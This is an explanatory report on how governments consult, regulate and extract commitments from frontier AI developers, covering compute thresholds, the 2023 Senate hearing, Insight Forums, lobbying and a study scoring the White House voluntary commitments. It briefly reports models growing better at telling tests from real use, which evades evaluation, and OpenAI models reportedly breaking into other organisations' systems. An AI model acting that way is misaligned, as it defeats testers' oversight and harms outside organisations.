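# How governments deal with frontier AI developers and try to coordinate AI policy

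## Why governments turned to AI companies, and how laws define a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time. The companies that train such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are frontier developers. Since spring 2023, governments have called these companies to meetings and hearings, accepted their promises, tested their models, passed laws about them and tried to agree on common rules with each other. Most of the leading developers are American, so much of this has happened in Washington.

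### Large generative models

A large generative model is software that produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. It uses a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are called parameters, or weights, and the largest models have around a trillion of them. The model acquires its knowledge through training rather than having programmers write it in by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the process. Developers first collect and clean a huge body of data. In pre-training, the network processes that data for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. A language model mainly practises predicting the next token, which is a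 word or a piece of a word. Post-training then rewards good answers and penalises bad ones, and engineers add filters, web access and a chat window to make a product. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Training an AI model produces an enormous list of numbers. Nobody can reliably tell from these numbers what the model will be able to do, so anyone who wants to know, including a regulator, needs access to the model to run and test it.

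OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free research preview of a model that could hold a conversation and answer follow-up questions, and asked users for feedback (OpenAI, 2022). GPT-4 followed in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it scored in about the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, whereas its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom 10%. Progress was uneven. The score on the law school admission test rose from about the 40th percentile to the 88th, but GPT-4 got the same low grade as GPT-3.5 on a school-leavers' exam in English language and composition.

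In the same document, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety. Its researchers had predicted part of the model's performance on programming problems before training ended, by extrapolating from models that used a thousandth of the compute or less. A government that wanted such a forecast had to ask the developer for it.

### The information gap

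The companies held the models, computing power, specialised staff and test results, and universities could offer no substitute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 87 notable models from industry in 2025, including 19 from OpenAI, and one from academia, based on a hand-picked list from the research group Epoch AI. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of that year's 95 models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have also stopped disclosing how much data their latest models learn from and how long training takes. Lynch's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the major developers' average score on an openness index fell from 58 points to 40 in a year.

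Some of this secrecy protects trade secrets, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that it is sometimes necessary. The report finds that outsiders know least about systems that companies use internally and do not release. *The Closing Window* (2026) goes further, warning that a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official had heard of it. The paper proposes requiring companies to report capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, and protecting employees who raise the alarm. It concedes that officials would still struggle to interpret this information, because a benchmark score does not translate easily into a level of risk. Models have also become better at telling tests from real use, so even the developer's own testers may miss a dangerous ability.

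Officials therefore relied on the companies for explanations as well as data. According to SiliconANGLE, industry's share of the witnesses at congressional hearings on AI has tripled since 2017, while the presence of neutral academics has fallen sharply. Legislators who learn about a technology mainly from the companies they might regulate cannot easily check what those companies tell them.

A government that acts early may adopt rules that do nothing or do harm, but one that waits for better evidence may leave its public exposed to harm in the meantime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma".

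### Instruments in order of legal force

Consultation is the weakest means governments have used. Officials invite comments, hold a meeting or question an executive at a hearing, but the company takes on no new duty. A voluntary commitment goes one step further. The company makes a public promise to a government, though no statute requires it to make or keep that promise. If the government finds a breach, it can usually do little more than publicise it.

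A code is a single text that sets out in more detail the practices expected of many companies. Its force depends on the law behind it. The G7's Hiroshima code of October 2023 is not backed by any law. The EU code of practice lets providers of general-purpose models show that they comply with the EU AI Act, so a company that ignores it must prove its compliance some other way. But following the code does not create a legal presumption that a company complies. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, points out that only "harmonised standards", which the official European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, do so. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

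An executive order is an instruction from the US president to federal agencies. It can impose requirements on companies only through powers that the Constitution or Congress has already given the executive branch. A later president can cancel it, as happened to the 2023 order that required developers to report their largest training runs.

A statute binds companies directly and lasts until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A treaty is the strongest commitment between states, because a government that ratifies one is obliged to the others to carry it out. It usually affects companies only after each state has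 written the treaty's duties into its own law.

Statements by the Group of Seven (G7) do not legally bind its member states or any company, though they look like treaties to many readers. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union takes part in its meetings. It has no founding treaty, permanent secretariat or court. Its leaders or ministers approve statements by consensus, usually at the end of a meeting. They do not intend these statements to be legally binding, no parliament ratifies them, and there is no penalty for breaching them. A statement may still have effects later if governments copy its wording into their own laws.

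### Training compute as a legal threshold

Lawmakers who regulate frontier models have to specify whom the rules cover. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that legal thresholds are sharp lines even though risk rises gradually. Lawmakers therefore compromise between what worries them and what can be measured. The three measures in use are training compute, tested capability, and company size.

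Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer spends on training a model. For a large language model that uses all its parameters on every token, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a short formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six has a simple origin. When the network processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations again, which makes two plus four. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

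6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

This is above 10^25, the level at which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", but below the 10^26 threshold in the 2023 US order. The model's developer would have had extra duties in Europe but no duty to report in the United States under that threshold. To reach the US threshold, a developer would need to train a 400-billion-parameter model on about 42 trillion tokens.

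A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved in practice. In one example from the European Commission (2025), 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 at half of peak speed come to 6.5 × 10^23 operations. The Commission accepts errors of up to 30% in these estimates.

Compute thresholds appeal to governments partly because officials can define, measure and verify compute fairly easily. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers, since only a costly training run can cross it. Because a company plans its computing budget before training starts, it can also warn a regulator before there is a model to test.

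Where to set the threshold depends on its purpose. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler explain that the US order set its threshold above the frontier at the time, to give the government early notice of the next generation of models, while the EU aimed at the frontier itself. Both thresholds have since fallen relative to the frontier. No model on the market had passed 10^26 when the order appeared. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, was the first, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Maldonado in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The EU threshold is becoming outdated faster. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that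 the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one.

A fixed compute threshold catches more models as training budgets grow. It also misses others, because better methods keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a new purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". The student can inherit much of the teacher's ability, yet under the European Commission's guidelines the compute used to train the teacher does not count towards the student's total. Because a student needs a teacher, distillation spreads existing abilities and cannot by itself push the frontier forward. A rule that covers teachers will therefore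 still tend to catch a new ability where it first appears, but it will not cover the students that later acquire it.

Compute used after training is the harder case. "Reasoning" models work through many intermediate steps before they answer, and a user can also have a model try a problem many times and keep the best result. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability which needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute when answering. These figures are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. Ansari also compared the EU threshold, the 2023 US order and the emerging British code, and found that none of them addressed compute at the time of use.

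Defenders of the threshold have answered some of these criticisms. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* responds to the worry that developers could hide a training run by spreading it over many sites. It finds it far-fetched that a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, with a good chance of being caught. A more modest defence is that compute only has to work as a filter. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute is a very imperfect proxy for risk, useful for identifying models that deserve a closer look but unfit for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. If compute is only a filter, some false alarms are tolerable. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious failure, and the critics have the stronger argument on that point.

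### Measured capability and company size

A rule can instead refer to what a model can do. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a model falls into the stricter class if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training a model with more than 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that it meets this test. A provider may rebut the presumption by showing that its model is weaker, and the Commission may place a model below that threshold in the stricter class. The US order of June 2026 uses a classified threshold of cyber capability.

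Defining a frontier model by its capabilities is closer to what governments worry about, and the definition can keep up with changes in the technology. But governments again have to rely on information they may lack, because a model's capabilities can't be measured until someone has built it and tested it well. Results vary with the tools testers give the model and the number of attempts they make. Benchmarks become less useful once many models score near the maximum. If an evaluation finds nothing, the testers may have looked in the wrong place, and when the developer runs the tests, the regulator depends on the developer's honesty.

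Company size is the least precise of the three measures and the easiest to check. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper argues that frontier AI laws should target large developers rather than models or uses, much as American law has regulated corporations for centuries. Such a rule can cover a company's security, its internal models and its treatment of staff who report dangers, regardless of how much compute went into any one product. But it can miss a young company with little revenue that trains a powerful model on investors' money, or a small company that distils another developer's model. It can also burden a rich company whose models are ordinary.

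American states have combined compute thresholds with developer size. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserves its strictest duties for developers with at least $500 million in revenue. New York's RAISE Act at first also covered distilled models, Maldonado writes, but amendments in March 2026 replaced that language with California's. The change made it easier to comply with both laws, but it removed one of the few provisions that dealt directly with distillation.

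*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) accepts that regulators will keep using rough proxies, since companies can predict how proxies apply, and recommends that any legal definition leave room for change. The European Commission can adjust the compute threshold without a new statute, while California's law requires only a yearly reassessment.

### Capability and use in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI in daily life by early 2026. Adoption differs widely between countries. Lynch puts it at 61% in Singapore and 28.3% in the United States. AI agents, models that use tools and carry out tasks with little supervision, completed 77.3% of the tasks on the Terminal-Bench test by April 2026, up from 20% in 2025. Their success rate on cybersecurity problems had risen from 15% in 2024 to 93%, and developers have released stronger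 models since.

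## Meetings, hearings and closed forums with company leaders

Officials who lack information about frontier models can ask the people who build them. The host, such as a head of government or committee chair, chooses the guests and the subject. Companies bring technical knowledge, some idea of what they will build next, and often a proposal for how to regulate them. Officials question them, attract publicity, and may later pursue legislation.

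How much outsiders can learn depends on the format. After a private meeting, the host usually publishes a short summary. A congressional hearing produces sworn testimony, a transcript and written answers to further questions. The guest list and prepared statements from a closed forum may become public, but the discussion does not.

### The first meetings in 2023

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, met Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, in Tokyo on 10 April 2023. According to Newshub's *OpenAI CEO considers opening office in Japan as its government eyes adoption* (2023), the chief cabinet secretary said that they had discussed the merits of AI and its risks, including invasion of privacy and copyright infringement. Italy had temporarily banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The Japanese government was considering whether to use tools like ChatGPT, and Altman was considering opening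 an office in Japan. LatestLY's *ChatGPT developer willing to open office in Japan amid concern over use* adds that G7 ministers were due to discuss the dangers of AI later that month. Kishida would chair the G7 leaders' summit in Hiroshima in May.

At a larger White House meeting on 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris and nine other senior officials met Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. According to the White House readout, they discussed the need for companies to be more open with policymakers and the public, ways to evaluate the safety and security of AI systems, and ways to protect those systems from attack. The two sides agreed that safeguards needed more work, and the executives promised to keep talking to the administration. The readout contains no statement by any of the four executives.

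President Biden dropped in and told the executives "I hope you can educate us" about what would best protect society, MeriTalk reported. Harris said she had reminded them of their "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for the safety of their products, according to The Hindu.

The meeting's most concrete result was in place before it began. In the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023), held the day before, an official said major developers would let the public test their models that August at DEF CON 31, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. In this kind of test, called red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023) names seven participants: Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability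 AI. Thousands of people would probe the models on a platform built by Scale AI and compare their behaviour with two voluntary government documents on responsible AI. The developers could then fix the faults, but no law required them to. The Hindu reported that Heather Frase of Georgetown University's CSET told reporters a one-time event might be less thorough than a prolonged audit.

The administration consulted other groups separately from the chief executives, whom it had asked about safeguards for the technology as a whole. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Takes New Steps* describes a listening session on 23 May for workers from call centres, trucking, warehousing, health care and gig work. Officials asked the workers about their employers' use of automated surveillance.

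Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May. Their joint statement, published as the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), mentions risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", meaning threats to humanity's survival. The executives agreed to work with the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government unit with £100 million in initial funding. The taskforce provided officials with a technical team to which companies could give information and access, a practical follow-up that the White House readout lacked. Two days later Sunak met Pichai. The UK Government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023) emphasises Google's importance to the British technology sector and the country's ambition to become a "science and technology superpower". Like Kishida's government, Sunak's wanted both to supervise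 these companies and to attract them.

### The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023

Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the first congressional hearing in his series on AI oversight by playing a speech that ChatGPT had written and software had read in a clone of his voice. Three witnesses then testified under oath: Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had founded AI companies and become a prominent critic of the industry. The transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) shows that all three supported regulation but wanted to regulate different things.

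| | Altman (OpenAI) | Marcus (New York University) | Montgomery (IBM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to regulate | Models above a threshold of capability | Systems meant for very wide release | Particular high-risk uses, not the technology itself |
| New agency | Yes, with power to grant and withdraw licences | Yes, probably at cabinet level, with an international body too | At first no; later agreed that a tailored agency might be needed |
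| Before release | Tests for dangerous abilities and independent audits | A safety case reviewed by outside scientists, as for new drugs | Impact assessments for high-risk uses |
| A six-month pause | No | A pause on mass deployment until there are good safety cases | Doubted that it was practical |

Senator Dick Durbin could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". But when Senator Mazie Hirono asked how a licensing scheme would work, Altman said it was meant for much more powerful systems that might take a long time to arrive, not for what current models could do. OpenAI could therefore support licensing without asking for a licence for GPT-4. Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that training compute would be the easiest threshold to use, though capability would be more accurate. He suggested that licensing should be triggered by capabilities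 such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents.

Several senators doubted that an agency would work. Josh Hawley said that industries usually end up controlling the agencies that supervise them, and proposed letting people who are harmed sue the companies instead. Blumenthal warned that companies would "run circles around" any regulator without enough money and scientific expertise. Earlier in the hearing, Senator John Kennedy had asked Altman, whose own company would be regulated, whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had proposed. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people.

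Public questioning also produced information that OpenAI might not otherwise have disclosed. Altman testified that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. Durbin, Blumenthal, Kennedy and Thom Tillis later sent him written questions. Outside groups could submit material, and the published record includes letters from the advocacy group Public Knowledge, the rival developer Stability AI and a member of the Alphabet Workers Union. The record is more than 1,480 pages long, and one report from the Center for AI and Digital Policy fills most of it. Some of the consultation was private, and Blumenthal thanked OpenAI and IBM for meeting with senators before the hearing.

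In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach (2026) sorted 15 hours of testimony from this hearing and the next five into themes. Leach found three ideas that companies promoted and senators shared: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must stay ahead to protect American values. Leach argues that these ideas made strict regulation seem pointless or unpatriotic. On AI's benefits, Altman told the senators that existing systems could not yet cure cancer or solve climate change, but at the second hearing Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification.

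Other examples in the study are weaker evidence of influence. Leach quotes Nvidia's William Dally as saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker as using the same metaphor, but Booker used it at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Durbin praised AI's potential in an opening statement, before any witness had spoken. The senators may have picked up these ideas from companies in private or from the news, but we can't tell which from the hearings. The witness count is also uncertain, because Leach finds ten industry representatives among 16 participants but elsewhere gives a total of 21 witnesses. Leach also classes Marcus and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as partly from industry, though both had signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models.

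### The AI Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary committee hearings were too slow for AI. Between 13 September and 6 December 2023, he and Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young held nine private AI Insight Forums on subjects including elections, copyright, privacy, national security and "doomsday scenarios". In *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks for the Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, he argued that Congress needed help from developers, but also from sceptics in labour unions, civil rights groups and the industry itself.

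Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023) described the plan for the first forum, which would last at least six hours, with the hosts leading the questioning in the morning. Other senators could attend but not question the speakers or make remarks. The guests included Altman, Pichai, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, along with some union and civil society leaders. The day before the meeting, Fortune (2023) pointed out that the public would not know exactly what happened inside. Afterwards, according to FedScoop, Schumer gave reporters a list of topics that included openly released models, health care, elections, displaced workers and the choice of regulator, but the list did not show which executive had asked for what.

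Outsiders pieced together the rest from guest lists, written statements and interviews with attendees. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, counted 108 attendees at the first six forums. Industry was the largest group, with 44 attendees (41%), followed by civil society (including unions and think tanks) with nearly 40 and universities with 14. After seven forums, 13 of 127 attendees had come from labour unions. The four hosts, who called themselves the Senate AI Working Group, said that more than 150 experts took part in all.

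The mix of attendees varied greatly between sessions. Most of the 21 attendees at the national security forum came from technology and defence, and the rest included two civil society groups and one union. Schumer stressed competition with China in his opening remarks and put the first questions to Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Miller reports that Schmidt and most of the industry representatives called for more public spending on military AI. Matthew Biggs, the union president, replied that Congress should oversee such spending strictly. Attendees said little about the risks of spending more on military AI.

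The forum on doomsday scenarios was better balanced. Schumer asked each of the 17 participants to estimate the probability that highly capable AI would lead to catastrophe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Miller that those who answered "zero" were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. The individual answers were never published, so outsiders cannot check this. Russell had signed the same open letter as Marcus and Bengio and had a stake in the argument himself, though not a financial one.

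Schumer promised legislation within months. The nine long meetings gave the senators a shared education in AI but did not produce a bill. The hosts later published a policy roadmap and left the Senate's committees to draft bills.

### A standing board and a White House lunch

Unlike a single meeting, an advisory board can build up knowledge over time. In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security created the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise it on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. The 22 members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, as well as academics, public officials and civil rights leaders. That November the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, that divided responsibility for safety among developers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators. In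 January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, ending the board after nine months.

President Trump had a closed-door lunch with technology executives on 29 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026). The guests included Amodei, Pichai, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Trump and the executives then walked out to the White House driveway, where he took questions for about half an hour and presented the voluntary White House Accord. He also spoke of setting up a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but named no members.

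### Why governments consult companies

The best argument for these meetings is that officials can get some information only from the companies. A university scientist could not have told the Senate whether OpenAI was training GPT-5. Consultation is also fast. The White House gathered the four chief executives less than two months after the release of GPT-4, while the European Union was still negotiating an AI Act first proposed in 2021. Companies can also voluntarily grant immediate access to their models, as the seven developers did for DEF CON. A government without its own technical staff may write unworkable rules if it excludes the only people who have built the systems.

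These advantages depend on the companies' goodwill, since companies can withdraw access and choose what to leave out when they explain the technology. Officials can reduce this dependence by hiring their own specialists, questioning executives under oath and inviting people who know enough to contradict them. At the Senate hearing, for example, Marcus told the senators that the large companies' plan came down to "Trust us" and asked for independent scientists to examine models before release.

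### Regulatory capture

Critics worry that consultation leads to regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's broad definition of capture as the process by which special interests affect any form of state intervention. The paper argues that the danger is greatest where technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All of this is true of frontier AI. Policymakers who recognise that they lack knowledge seek out experts, many of whom work for the companies.

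People use the term for two fears. One is that large companies will get rules passed that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Marcus raised this at the hearing, warning of rules that achieve little except to "keep out the little players". Altman had just told the senators that the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, with lighter rules for start-ups, open-source projects and independent researchers. A high threshold would spare most small developers, but a new company trying to catch up with the leaders would need a licence just when it began to threaten them.

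*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) questions whether companies want such rules, arguing that technology firms have rarely lobbied for regulation to shut out competitors in recent decades and have more often used existing rules to their advantage. It predicts that an AI regulator would face pressure from many other groups whose income AI may threaten, including lawyers, universities, media companies and the health care industry. According to Miller, participants at the doomsday forum quickly rejected the idea that companies were exaggerating the dangers to keep rivals out, but employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were in the room.

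The other fear is that companies will prevent effective rules. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that regulation would be absent, weak or too focused on some goals at the expense of others. In 15 of the 17 interviews, they said industry gains influence through agenda-setting, which means helping to decide which problems officials discuss. Advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10 and the management of information in nine. The interviews show how people close to the process think it works, but they do not measure how often a company has changed a government's decision.

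Research funding may influence policy before any meeting takes place. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a large majority of academic computer scientists have at some point received money from large technology companies or worked for them. It compares some calls for more evidence on AI risk with earlier campaigns by the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used doubt to delay regulation. Industry ties are a reason to check a researcher's work more carefully, but they do not make the work wrong.

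Companies can also submit written evidence when a regulator invites public comments, a channel that *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines. Because anyone can comment, companies may have a greater advantage in lobbying and testimony. If so, much of their influence depends on access and personal contact, and counting the documents they submit will miss it.

Congress has not created the licensing agency that Altman recommended, which counts against the fear that OpenAI would use the hearing to obtain rules against its rivals. The lack of action fits the fear of too little regulation better, but Congress had also failed for years to pass a general privacy law or regulate social media, as several senators complained at the hearing. Senators who agreed that rules were needed could still disagree about what they should be.

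### Public requests and private lobbying

OpenAI is the clearest example of a company whose public requests differed from its lobbying. In September 2022 it sent European officials a white paper on the draft AI Act. Time magazine obtained the white paper and published it in June 2023. In it, OpenAI maintained that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could put it to high-risk uses. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) cites the white paper as an example of regulatory capture, because OpenAI had argued for a narrow reading of how the rules on high-risk systems applied to general-purpose models. Eight months after OpenAI sent the white paper, Altman told the Senate that government intervention would be "critical".

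OpenAI told Time that European policymakers had asked for its comments, and that both the draft law and the company's public statements had changed since then. This defence has some merit. Altman wanted licences for very powerful future models, while the white paper concerned duties for models already on sale, and a company could sincerely hold both positions. But together they amount to supporting strict rules later and resisting rules now, which is also what a company would want if it cared only about its costs.

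Altman's public position also changed after his 2023 testimony. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in May 2025, he said that requiring government approval before companies could release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. IBM's position at the 2023 hearing was easier to reconcile with its business. The company sells AI tools to other businesses, and it asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

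### Lobbying and campaign money

Spending on political influence grew along with the AI industry. OpenAI disclosed that it spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Political donations were soon much larger. In 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave a combined $25 million to MAGA Inc., a political action committee aligned with President Trump, according to federal election records reported by The Straits Times. AI executives and investors were among the committee's largest individual donors that year. On the day of the September 2026 lunch, Google and Meta were among the sponsors listed at a White House event for a new government AI tool.

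The Brockmans gave the money as individuals, and the records do not show that it bought a meeting or changed a policy. Heads of leading AI companies would probably have been invited anyway. Amodei attended the same lunch even though Anthropic has publicly disagreed with the administration on AI regulation. Still, donations this large make it harder for the public to tell whether officials are listening to an executive because of expertise or because of the money, especially when the discussion is private.

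People and companies in the AI industry fund opposing political groups. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes strict AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards. Each side can present its spending as a defence against the other's, while voters who want neither side to shape the rules have no comparable fund.

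## Voluntary commitments and whether companies keep them

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration about how they would develop AI. Vice President Harris had met four chief executives at the White House eleven weeks earlier. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

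The administration presented the promises as a first step. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an unofficial copy of the document, notes that the government was also preparing an executive order and intended to pursue bipartisan legislation. The companies said they would keep the promises until regulations on the same issues took effect. The promises have outlasted the executive order, which President Trump cancelled in January 2025, and Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI.

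### The eight promises of 2023

The document groups the promises under safety, security and trust. Outsiders can check some of them much more easily than others.

| Aim | What the companies promised | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1. Have staff and outside experts red-team their models for dangers, including help with weapons and cyberattacks | Partly: published test results, but not the tests a company skipped or kept private |
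| Safety | 2. Share information about risks with governments and other companies | Very little: membership of a forum, but not what members tell each other |
| Security | 3. Protect unreleased model weights from thieves and disloyal staff | Very little: good security is partly secret |
| Security | 4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses | Yes: a reward scheme has to be public to work |
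| Trust | 5. Develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-made sound and images | Yes: anyone with a detection tool can test the output |
| Trust | 6. Publish their models' capabilities, limits, suitable uses and safety evaluations | Yes, though not whether the account is complete |
| Trust | 7. Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | Partly: published research, but not its influence inside the company |
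| Trust | 8. Develop AI to help with society's greatest challenges | Hardly: almost any medical or climate project would count |

The promises most relevant to a catastrophe are among the hardest to check, because companies test for dangerous abilities, guard their model weights and warn officials mostly in private. They have some good reasons for keeping this work private.

The original promises also covered less than they seemed to. In July 2023 the companies limited them to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Read literally, this let a company release a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without testing it. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one, which made more sense for companies behind the frontier.

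### Scoring sixteen companies

The government set up no system to monitor the promises, so outside researchers did the first thorough check. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions based on the document's wording. The promise on model weights, for example, became three questions about whether a company has cybersecurity measures for its weights, has a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits access to the weights to staff who need it.

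A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the question described. The researchers searched blog posts, technical reports, safety policies and similar material published up to the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, giving a source and a quotation each time. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on vague promises.

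The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%.

These top six were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The July 2023 signatories also scored higher than those who joined in September, by 69% to 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises were a better fit for the first group's existing business practices. Large developers can also afford more people to write safety documents.

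Companies scored lowest on securing model weights. Eleven scored zero, and the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) got two of the three points. The study's abstract gives an average of 17% and its results section 22.9%, but the individual company scores fit the lower figure. The lack of evidence on weight security is serious because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Companies averaged only 34% on rewarding outside reports of weaknesses, and eight scored zero. This is harder to excuse, since a company gains nothing by hiding a reward scheme.

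The highest average, 92% for identifying AI-made content, is misleading because half the companies had no models that made sound or images and received the points anyway. The other eight still averaged a respectable 84%.

Some points were easy to earn. All sixteen companies received one for joining a forum to share information, because all belonged to a consortium set up by the US AI Safety Institute. Every company also described what its models could do, which helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the institute test their models directly. No company received the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

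### What public evidence can establish

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may still have kept its promise, since only the sixth promise required companies to publish anything. A developer may, for example, protect its model weights well but keep the details private to avoid helping attackers. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that for each of the three questions on weight security, at least one company's public documents were satisfactory. The others could probably have disclosed more without making theft easier.

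A point can also overstate a company's compliance, because companies earn points for publishing a suitable description of a practice, whether or not anyone has inspected it. The researchers gave credit for a helpful step even if the company's other actions worked against it. Meta, for example, earned its point on child protection for working with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

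OpenAI scored highly but did not receive the point for empowering its trust and safety teams. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings some months before its models started breaking into other organisations' systems. Journalists learned of those warnings long after the study's cut-off date, and a method that relies on a company's own publications would be unlikely to find such warnings.

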